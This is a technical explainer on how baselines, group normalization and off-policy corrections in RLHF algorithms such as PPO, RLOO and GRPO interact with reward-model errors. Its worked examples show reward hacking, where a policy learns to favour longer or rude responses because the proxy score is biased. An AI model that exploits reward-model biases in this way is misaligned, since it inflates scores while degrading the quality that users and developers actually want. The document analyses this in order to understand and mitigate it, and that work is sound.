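# How baselines and advantage normalization affect reward model errors in RLHF

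## Background: reward models, policy gradients and baselines

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and remains a standard part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that its responses score higher. The model being trained in this last step is called the policy because it is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

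The reward model's score is an estimate of a response's quality, and it is sometimes wrong. Policy gradient algorithms subtract a reference value, called the baseline, from this score, and some then divide the result by a measure of how widely the scores spread. Both steps are meant to make training steadier, but they also act on the errors in the score.

### From choices to scores

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of preference data. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, a short explanation and a new date. The other tells the student to say they are busy and let the professor deal with it. An annotator picks the first. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, but no grade for either response.

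To get grades out of choices, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the logistic formula, an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring either of two responses with equal scores, a 73% chance of preferring a response that leads by 1, and a 95% chance of preferring one that leads by 3. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives the worth of each response plus a random disturbance, and picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), this gives exactly the logistic formula.

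Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 point below. The reward model is usually a language model with one linear layer on top that maps its final hidden state to a single number.

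This loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for the email prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the data cannot determine the general level of the scores for a prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward function is unique only if the score of some reference response is fixed in advance. An email answer that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a cooking answer that scores 2.

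### From scores to updates

The policy's training objective has two terms:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the average score $\hat r$ from the reward model. The second, the KL penalty, is weighted by $\beta$ and measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) explains the penalty as a way of keeping the policy near the kind of text the reward model saw in training.

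To raise the first term one needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters increases the average score most. For one prompt, with the reward model held fixed,

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\hat r(x,y) = \sum_y \hat r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The last step uses the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The resulting policy gradient is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability, so we can estimate it by sampling. The algorithm draws some responses, scores them, and adjusts each one's probability in proportion to its score.

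Suppose the policy can give only two responses, A and B, and has a single parameter $\theta$, with $\pi(A)=\sigma(\theta)$, so raising $\theta$ makes A more likely. At $\theta = 0$, each response has probability one half, and the gradient of the log-probability is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. Let A score 3 and B score 2. Sampling A moves $\theta$ by $3 \times 0.5 = +1.5$ (times the learning rate). Sampling B moves it by $2 \times (-0.5) = -1.0$, which makes the worse response more likely because its score is positive. The average step is $+0.25$, which correctly favors A, but individual steps are much larger and point in opposite directions.

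If we subtract 2.5 from both scores, sampling A gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = +0.25$ and sampling B gives $(-0.5)\times(-0.5) = +0.25$. The average update is the same as before, but the individual updates no longer depend on which response is sampled. The 2.5 is a baseline, and the score minus the baseline is the advantage. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected update unchanged.

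The advantage $A$ measures how much better a response did than expected. Ono and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a sampled response, taken in isolation, changes its log-probability by $\eta\,A\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2$. The step size and the squared norm cannot be negative, so the sign of $A$ alone determines whether the response becomes more or less likely.

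### Five ways of computing an advantage

The common algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline and whether they rescale the result after subtracting it. REINFORCE, the oldest, is the policy gradient above with some baseline subtracted. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a critic, an additional network that predicts the reward the policy will receive, and uses the prediction as its baseline. PPO also limits each update by removing the incentive to move a response's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction from its value when the policy produced the response.

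The critic takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically another copy of a large language model. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) do without it by sampling a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and comparing their rewards with each other. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Dr.GRPO omits this division. Another option, which takes less compute, is to compare each response's reward with those of the whole batch, across many prompts. *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes one such method, REINFORCE++, which needs only one response per prompt but whose baseline is a poor estimate of the expected reward for any particular prompt.

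| Method | What it subtracts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | The critic's prediction, token by token | Nothing in the basic formula; implementations often normalize over the batch |
| RLOO | Mean reward of the other $G-1$ responses to the prompt | Nothing |
| GRPO | Mean reward of all $G$ responses to the prompt | Standard deviation of those $G$ rewards |
| Dr.GRPO | Mean reward of all $G$ responses to the prompt | Nothing |
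| Batch-normalized REINFORCE | Mean over the whole batch of prompts | Standard deviation over the whole batch |

For a group of four responses with scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, so the Dr.GRPO advantages are −2, −1, 0 and 3. RLOO compares each response with the mean of the other three. For the last response that mean is 2, which gives an advantage of 4, and the four advantages are −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4. These are 4/3 times the Dr.GRPO values, and Lambert proves that the two methods always differ by the factor $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size. GRPO divides the Dr.GRPO values by the group's standard deviation, here 1.87, to get −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. All three methods give the same signs and the same proportions within the group. GRPO differs from the other two in how large one prompt's advantages are relative to another's, because it divides by a standard deviation that varies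 between prompts.

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning with tools, describes a hybrid called RLOO++, which computes leave-one-out advantages, then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. Methods also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. As Lambert explains, PPO and RLOO normally subtract it from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales the reward but not the penalty.

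### Four parts of a score

Write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true reward, the quality that developers want the score to measure. The proxy reward, the number that training actually maximizes, is then

$$\hat r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + c(x) + e(x,y) + \varepsilon.$$

The prompt offset $c(x)$ is an error shared by all responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain it. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured one such offset in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male, where this should not affect the answer. A policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a public reward model scored each response under both versions of the prompt. Responses whose text needed no change between versions scored on average 0.243 higher under the white version of the prompt than under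 the black version, and 0.236 higher under the male version than under the female version.

That average leaves out a second effect. Responses that the policy wrote for the white prompt scored 0.331 higher under it than under the black prompt, while responses written for the black prompt scored only 0.153 higher under the white prompt. Demir and colleagues therefore split the gap into a constant of about 0.24 and a bonus of about 0.09 (0.15 for gender) that a response receives under the prompt it was written for. The bonus depends on the response's content, so it belongs in the third term.

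This response-dependent error, $e(x,y)$, is systematic and favors some responses to a prompt over others. Length is the standard example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that scores have correlated with length independently of quality since RLHF was first used on language models, and points to a cause in the preference data, where longer responses are overrepresented among those annotators chose. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds that paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type can also raise scores.

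The direction of such an error can differ between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested whether five reward models scored correct answers to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones when the correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model did much better with the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for verbosity, did worse with them, even ranking concise wrong answers above long correct ones. All five models did worse when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, with accuracy falling by 22.6% on average.

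These errors can affect the reward more than response quality does. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on human preference pairs selected for conflicts of style. Four of the five agreed with the human choice in fewer than 37% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The last term, $\varepsilon$, is reward noise, which is random error unrelated to the response that averages out over repeated scoring. A typical source is a language model judge that writes out a rating using random sampling, so the same response may get a 3 one time and a 4 the next. Demir and colleagues had three such judges rate responses from 0 to 4, and all three gave the same rating in 65% to 81% of cases, depending on the data and rubric. Some of the disagreement must reflect stable differences between the judges, so the disagreement rate overstates the noise.

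A conventional reward model, by contrast, always gives the same text the same score. Its errors may look random across responses, but scoring the same response repeatedly does not average them out, so they belong in $e(x,y)$. Annotator mistakes that the reward model has learned in training also belong there.

### Reward hacking and the gold-model test

Suppose that, for the student's email, the polite response has a true reward of 2 and the rude one has a true reward of 1. The prompt offset adds 5 to both, and the rude response gets a length bonus of 1.5 because it is longer. The proxy rewards are then 7 and 7.5. With their mean as the baseline, the polite response has an advantage of −0.25 and the rude one has +0.25, so training makes the rude response more likely and raises the average proxy reward.

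When this repeats over many updates, the result is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Ono and colleagues assume that flipped advantage signs like these are often the cause. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows a policy following a reward's errors in experiments that corrected the reward's length bias to four different degrees. With no correction, the reward favored short responses, and the policy's responses shrank by 35%. They grew by 34% with full correction, and the results for the two intermediate settings fell in between.

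Seeing reward hacking requires knowing the true reward, and human ratings are too costly to collect at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by letting a stronger reward model play the part of the truth. Their "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and from these labels they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and watched the gold score. It rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve

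$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

fitted well, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ here is unrelated to the penalty weight above). The gold score on this curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Gao and colleagues considered a toy case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, in proportion to the two variances. If the variances are equal, half of the gain in proxy score is also a gain in gold score. But the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does, so the decline in gold score they observed must come from errors with a different distribution or errors that depend on the content of responses.

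Researchers still use much the same test, with larger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons to find how far one can safely optimize for a given amount of preference data. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so their experiments did not test baselines. Ono and colleagues trained policies on summarization and general instructions. They compared Dr.GRPO with several defenses against reward hacking by how often the gold model ranked each method's output higher.

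The test measures only the damage from disagreements between the gold and proxy models. The gold model is itself a reward model, and Fein and colleagues found length and hedging biases even in the top-ranked ones. When the two models share a bias, the test scores it as quality.

Each operation in the table acts on the sum of the true reward and the errors. The question is whether subtracting a baseline or dividing by a spread removes each error, passes it to the policy at its original size, or enlarges it relative to the true reward.

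## Which reward errors a baseline removes and which it leaves

A baseline can remove the prompt offset, which is the error shared by every response to a prompt. No baseline reduces the effect of a bonus for length or bold type on the policy, and random noise stays in the individual updates. A one-line proof shows this under two conditions that real training systems often don't meet.

### Why the expected update stays the same

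Let $s(y) = \nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ be the gradient of a response's log-probability. Without a baseline, sampling $y$ gives the update $\hat r\,s(y)$. With one, it gives $(\hat r-b)\,s(y)$, so the average update changes by $-\mathbb{E}[b\,s(y)]$. If $b$ does not depend on which response the policy samples, it comes out of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[b\,s(y)] = b\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

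The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 for every setting of the parameters, so the gradient of that sum is zero. With two equally likely responses, as in the earlier example, $s$ is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. These average to zero, and still do when both are multiplied by the same $b$. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) used the same argument in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* to add baselines to a related family of methods, which train a language model to match a target distribution instead of maximizing a reward.

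The baseline may be random and may differ between prompts, as long as it is independent of the sampled response given the prompt. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that it can therefore depend on other responses to the same prompt if the policy sampled them independently. RLOO relies on this. The same argument applies to each token, because the next-token probabilities also sum to 1. PPO's critic can therefore use the prompt and all earlier tokens in its prediction, but not the token whose probability the update is about to change.

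In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe to predict a prompt's expected reward from the policy's hidden states, including its states while writing a response. This prediction depends on the response, so using it as the baseline for the same response would violate the independence condition and bias the gradient. They instead sampled two responses per prompt and used the prediction from each as the baseline for the other.

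If $b$ depends on $y$, the bias term $\mathbb{E}[b(y)\,s(y)]$ is the gradient of the average of $b(y)$, so subtracting $b(y)$ amounts to training on a different reward, $\hat r(y)-b(y)$. In the extreme case, a baseline that predicts each response's score perfectly makes every advantage zero, and the policy learns nothing. A developer could also use this effect deliberately to correct the reward itself, by estimating the length bonus in each score and subtracting it. That can work, but it requires an estimate of the bonus that no ordinary baseline provides.

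### The baseline with the least variance

In statistical terms a baseline is a control variate. Suppose an estimate is noisy, and a second quantity with a known mean tends to rise and fall with it. Subtracting the second quantity cancels some of the noise, and adding back its known mean keeps the average right. Here the second quantity is $b\,s(y)$, whose mean is zero. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, define the variance of a gradient estimate as its expected squared length minus the squared length of its mean. Since no valid baseline changes the mean, the best one minimizes

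$$V(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r-b)^2\,\|s\|^2\big].$$

Setting the derivative $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(\hat r-b)\|s\|^2]$ to zero gives

$$b^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}, \qquad V(b) = V(b^\star) + (b-b^\star)^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big].$$

The baseline that minimizes gradient variance is the average reward weighted by each response's squared gradient norm. Any other baseline adds variance in proportion to the square of its distance from this one. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same weighted average for language models. This baseline equals the mean reward exactly when reward and squared gradient norm are uncorrelated across the responses to a prompt. Keane and Gao prove this for the case where every response has the same squared norm, a condition they expect real problems to rarely meet.

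When two responses, A and B, have different rewards, the mean reward equals the variance-minimizing baseline $b^\star$ only if the policy is equally likely to sample either one. Suppose A has probability 0.9 and reward 1, while B has reward 0. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to A's logit, $s$, is then $+0.1$ for A and $-0.9$ for B. Because $b^\star$ weights each sample's reward by $s^2$, a sample of B counts 81 times as much as a sample of A, and $b^\star$ is only 0.1, while the mean reward is 0.9. With $b^\star$ as the baseline, the update is $+0.09$ for either response. With the mean, it is $+0.01$ for A and $+0.81$ for B, a variance of 0.0576. The variance is only 0.0009 without a baseline, so subtracting the mean increases it. If both rewards are 5 higher, subtracting the mean reduces the variance instead, from 2.34 to 0.0576.

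In language models, gradient norms differ mainly because responses differ in length, and more tokens contribute to the gradient in a longer response. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) shows that if the squared norm is proportional to length, the optimal baseline $b^\star$ becomes a length-weighted mean of the rewards. Han and Hu add that longer responses tend to score higher in practice, so they expect the optimal baseline to lie above the mean reward.

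It is less clear how much the optimal baseline improves on the expected reward. Keane and Gao constructed cases in which the optimal baseline is arbitrarily better, but found that the two usually reduced variance about equally well. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a clearer advantage on mathematical reasoning and other benchmarks. At a fixed learning rate, its gradient-weighted baseline gave less noise relative to signal and better accuracy than PPO, RLOO, GRPO and ReMax on all four benchmarks. That baseline also included a KL term, and the other methods differ from it in more than their baselines, so the weighting may not account for all of the improvement.

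None of this removes a length bonus. Take two equally likely responses, of 100 and 300 tokens, that deserve scores of 1 and 2. The length-weighted baseline is 1.75, and the advantages are −0.75 and +0.25. If the reward model adds 1 to the longer response's score just for its length, the baseline rises to 2.5 and the advantages become −1.5 and +0.5. The gap between the advantages doubles from 1 to 2, as does the gap between the scores, because subtracting the same baseline from both scores doesn't change the gap between them.

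### The four parts of the score in the gradient

With the score split into true reward, prompt offset, response-dependent error and noise, the expected update for a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r-b)\,s\big] = \mathbb{E}[r^*s] + \underbrace{(c-b)\,\mathbb{E}[s]}_{0} + \mathbb{E}[e\,s] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,s]}_{0} = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r^*] + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[e].$$

The offset drops out of the expected policy gradient by the same proof as the baseline, because it is a baseline with the opposite sign. The noise also drops out, because its mean is zero for every response. The response-dependent error remains in full, and the policy learns to increase it as if it were part of the true reward.

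Han and Hu write the policy gradient as a covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat r, s)$. Adding a constant to one variable doesn't change a covariance, so only differences in $e$ between the responses that the policy currently gives can affect the update. Suppose a reward model scores bulleted lists 2 points too high. While the policy answers a prompt sometimes with a list and sometimes with prose, the error pushes it toward lists. Once the policy answers that prompt with a list every time, the 2 points are a constant offset and cancel, so the bias has no further effect there.

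A baseline also removes the constant part of the gap that Demir and colleagues measured between prompts about black and white people. On average, it probably removes the bonus for responses written for the prompt they are paired with too, because in training the policy writes every response for the prompt it is answering. Any difference in that bonus between responses to the same prompt would still affect the policy, but an average cannot show such differences.

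All four parts, however, contribute to the variance of individual updates. Raising every score for a prompt by $c$ raises both the mean reward and $b^\star$ by $c$, so using either as the baseline removes the offset from each advantage. A single baseline for all prompts cannot do this. If it differs from a prompt's $b^\star$ by $c$, it adds $c^2\,\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]$ to the variance. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]$, so an unsubtracted offset of 5 adds as much variance as random noise with a standard deviation of 5. No valid baseline can reduce the variance due to noise, because the baseline must be independent of the sampled response and of the random error in its score. Averaging over more responses, or over repeated scorings of the same response, does reduce it.

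### Two responses, one wrong update

Responses A and B again have probability 0.5 each and true rewards of 1 and 0. As in the email example, the reward model adds an offset of 5 to both and a bonus of 1.5 to B, the worse response, so A scores 6 and B scores 6.5. The policy's only parameter is the log-odds of A, so a positive update makes the better response more likely.

| Part of the score | A | B | Contribution to the expected update |
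|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Prompt offset | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Response-dependent error | 0 | 1.5 | −0.375 |
| Proxy reward | 6 | 6.5 | −0.125 |

The reward model scores A at 6 and B at 6.5, which makes the expected update $-0.125$ when it should be $+0.25$. With a baseline of 0, sampling A gives an update of $6\times0.5=+3$ and sampling B gives $6.5\times(-0.5)=-3.25$. With the mean score of 6.25 as the baseline, A gives $(-0.25)\times0.5=-0.125$ and B gives $0.25\times(-0.5)=-0.125$. The baseline reduces the variance from about 9.8 to zero but leaves the expected update unchanged, so every update now moves the policy in the wrong direction.

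In a batch of 100 responses with a baseline of 0, the total update favors A whenever the batch contains 53 or more samples of A, which occurs about 31% of the time. With a baseline of 6.25, it never favors A. The baseline of 0 is no safer, since its average update is just as wrong and large random steps also do harm. But a smooth training curve with low gradient variance is not evidence that the reward is right.

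Adding $+1$ or $-1$ to each score at random, with equal probability, would change the updates with the good baseline to $-0.125\pm0.5$. Their mean would not change, and more samples would average out the noise but not the effect of the bonus. The bonus reverses the mean update if and only if it exceeds the true difference of 1. With a bonus of 0.9, the policy would still move toward A, but at a tenth of the correct speed.

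The same split holds for the optimal policy. Korbak and colleagues prove that the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$. An offset multiplies this expression by the same factor for every response, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 cancels that factor. A response-dependent error multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their errors. In the example, with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, B's probability is 27% under the true reward and 62% under the proxy.

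### Where prompt offsets come from

Prompt offsets can arise because the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the overall level of a prompt's scores. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) studied how precisely a reward function can be inferred from unlimited amounts of different kinds of data. They treat the data as a function of the reward and ask which rewards would produce identical data. No learning algorithm can use that data to tell these rewards apart, so the reward is only partially identifiable.

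In one of their results, people compare complete sequences of actions and choose between them with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Leaving aside actions that can never occur, the data determine the total reward of every sequence up to a single constant. There is only one constant because people also compare sequences with different starting points. In RLHF, people only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant.

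Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that adding the same shift $c(x)$ to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. They add that training on numerical ratings does constrain the level of the scores. If people rate two responses 3 and 4 and the model scores them 8 and 9, the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as if the scores had matched the ratings, but the squared-error loss is 25 for each response.

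Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured how much real reward model scores vary between prompts. They used the validation prompts of HelpSteer2, a public dataset with two human-rated responses per prompt. Differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores, but an estimated share of about zero in the human ratings. Prompt length accounts for some of this. All 17 public models they checked scored responses to longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, and in ten of them the gap was clearly larger than in the human ratings.

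The pairwise loss doesn't change when all of a prompt's scores shift by the same amount, but this is unlikely to be the whole cause. Three of the six models were trained on ratings instead of pairs, and differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 57% of the variation in their scores, which overlaps with the 45% to 64% for the three trained on pairs. The scores also remained clustered by prompt when the experimenters replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction. Much of the prompt-level variation must therefore come from features that all the responses to a prompt share, like the bulleted lists above.

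Not all of the variation in reward model scores between prompts is error. On an older dataset, HelpSteer, human ratings also varied by prompt, and the models' average scores for a prompt correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the six models to pick the best 30% of responses from the whole pool, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's mean score. The subtraction lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A per-prompt baseline discards the same information, but the policy gradient doesn't need it, because the policy chooses between responses to a prompt and does not choose the prompts.

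By Skalse and colleagues' criterion, an ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Prompt offsets meet this criterion when the rewards are used to update a policy on its own responses, but not when they are used to select data across prompts.

The guarantee about differences within a prompt holds only if annotators err according to the assumed formula, because the size of a difference can be inferred only from how often they disagree or err. If annotators never erred, their comparisons would show only the order of the responses. Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model gives them 0, 0.1 and 2. The order is correct, but the middle response gets an advantage of −0.6 relative to the mean instead of zero. Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove such distortions because they differ between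 responses.

### When the policy learns from older responses

The proof averages over responses from the policy being updated. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) observes that, in practice, some mismatch between the model that generates responses and the model being trained is inevitable. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, and the policy has already changed after the first step. Large systems generate responses on separate machines, which may run a slightly older copy of the policy or round numbers differently.

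Suppose the policy has learned to give A with probability 0.8, but trains on old data in which A and B are equally common. This time the reward model's only error is the offset, so A scores 6 and B scores 5. The values of $s$ are now $+0.2$ for A and $-0.8$ for B. They still average to zero over the policy's own responses, but they average $-0.3$ over the old data.

| Baseline | Expected update, current responses | Expected update, old responses |
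|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.16 | −1.40 |
| 5 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| 5.5 | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| 7 | +0.16 | +0.70 |

With no baseline, an offset that should be harmless makes the policy unlearn the right answer. For data from another policy $\mu$, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\hat r-b)\,s\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\mu(\hat r,s) + \big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat r]-b\big)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[s].$$

Moving the policy along the average $\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]$ makes it imitate the data. A baseline below the mean reward of the data adds imitation, and one above it pushes the policy away from the data. The second term vanishes only when the baseline equals that mean. The mean reward for a prompt shifts with the offset, so subtracting it still removes the offset from old data. Baselines that miss part of the offset, such as a fixed number, a mean over many prompts or a critic that has not caught up, leave that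 part in the update.

The classic remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each update by the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. In the example, the ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the update is the correct $+0.16$ with any baseline. Ratios can become very large for long responses, so most systems cap them. Han and Hu show that capping lets reward offsets change the update again. If the ratios in the example are capped to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, the update without a baseline is $-0.88$, of which the offset contributes $-1$. They also show that subtracting the group mean removes the effect of offsets when the ratio applies to the whole response. When the ratio applies token by token, as in PPO, capping can leave a bias even with the group mean.

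*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) reports the same imitation term in systems whose only fault was a small numerical difference between the generating and training software. A policy should learn nothing from a reward of 1 for every response, but with this mismatch, the reward pulls the trained model toward the generating one. The generating model then receives the new weights while the mismatch remains, so the error compounds from step to step.

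In one experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on an arithmetic puzzle, using responses from a copy with slightly perturbed weights. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and most stable when the group mean was subtracted from those rewards. When the responses came from a fixed model instead, training was stable only with the rewards of 1 and 0. If the policy being trained had generated the responses itself, these choices would have given the same expected update apart from a constant factor.

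Subtracting the group mean shrinks the imitation term but does not eliminate it. The advantages in a group sum to zero over whole responses, but the expected advantage after a particular opening can still be positive or negative. Reward errors that differ between responses contribute to this, because an opening that usually leads to an undeserved bonus has a higher expected advantage than it should. Marek and Ryabinin propose score centering, which subtracts from each token's log-probability gradient the average of that gradient under the model copy that generates the responses. This removes the imitation term at every token, whatever the baseline. In models of up to 30 billion parameters, score centering matched or beat importance sampling when the generating copy ran at reduced numerical precision.

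Other researchers choose the baseline to steer learning from old data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the baseline's role in this setting as balancing positive and negative examples rather than reducing variance. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied the advantage $r-V$ with an adjustable baseline $V$. Lowering $V$ emphasizes high-reward responses, and Arnal et al. prove that the policy improves if $V$ is no higher than the expected reward.

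Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, interpret such a constant shift as pessimism, meaning caution about responses that the data hardly cover. They also find that training on another policy's data without importance weights on whole responses leaves the optimal policy unchanged only with a KL penalty and one particular baseline. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty is the same number for every response to a prompt, and the baseline must equal that number so that every advantage is zero. A reward offset shared by all responses to a prompt shifts this number by the same amount, so it cancels. Errors that differ between responses remain, because the policy is optimal for the rewards the algorithm receives, including their errors. Lowering the baseline to favor high-scoring responses also favors those that score highly because of such errors.

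## What a baseline changes besides variance

A valid baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, but training uses sampled updates, and each one changes which responses the policy is likely to sample next. Two baselines with the same expected gradient, and even the same variance, can therefore lead to different policies.

### Equal variance, different results

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed this in a bandit, a problem with a single choice between a few actions, each with its own reward. One prompt has this form if each complete response counts as an action. Their three actions had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started with 88% of its probability on the worst action and less than 1% on the best. They trained it with natural policy gradient, a variant that measures a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution instead of its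 parameters. In this bandit, sampling action $a$ then changes only that action's logit $\theta_a$, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Since variance grows with the squared distance from the variance-minimizing baseline $b^\star$, the baselines $b^\star-0.5$ and $b^\star+0.5$ have equal variance. With the lower one, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, in some runs on the 0.7 action. With the higher one, all 15 runs reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly. With $b^\star$ itself, some runs also ended on the 0.7 action.

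The difference comes from the sign of the advantage. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the actions it samples, which Chung and colleagues call committal behavior. With a high baseline, most advantages are negative and sampling an action makes a repeat less likely. In a smaller example with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, even the action with reward 0 has an advantage of +1. The share of runs that ended on that action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% across three increasing step sizes.

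Chung and colleagues found the same pattern in a four-room maze with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Low baselines reduced the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its choices) faster, and with the lowest baseline the policy got stuck without reaching any goal. The results with the ordinary policy gradient were less clear. Shifting the baseline up or down by the same amount made little difference in the maze. When the researchers scaled the shifts to the size of the advantages, the policy kept more entropy with higher baselines but earned less reward.

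### How the minimum-variance baseline can fail

Their counterexample uses the same three rewards, natural policy gradient and a policy that starts with equal probabilities. The baseline is $b^\star$, recomputed after every update.

1. At the start, all three actions have the same gradient norm, so $b^\star$ is the plain mean, 0.567. The second action is not the best, but its advantage is +0.133.
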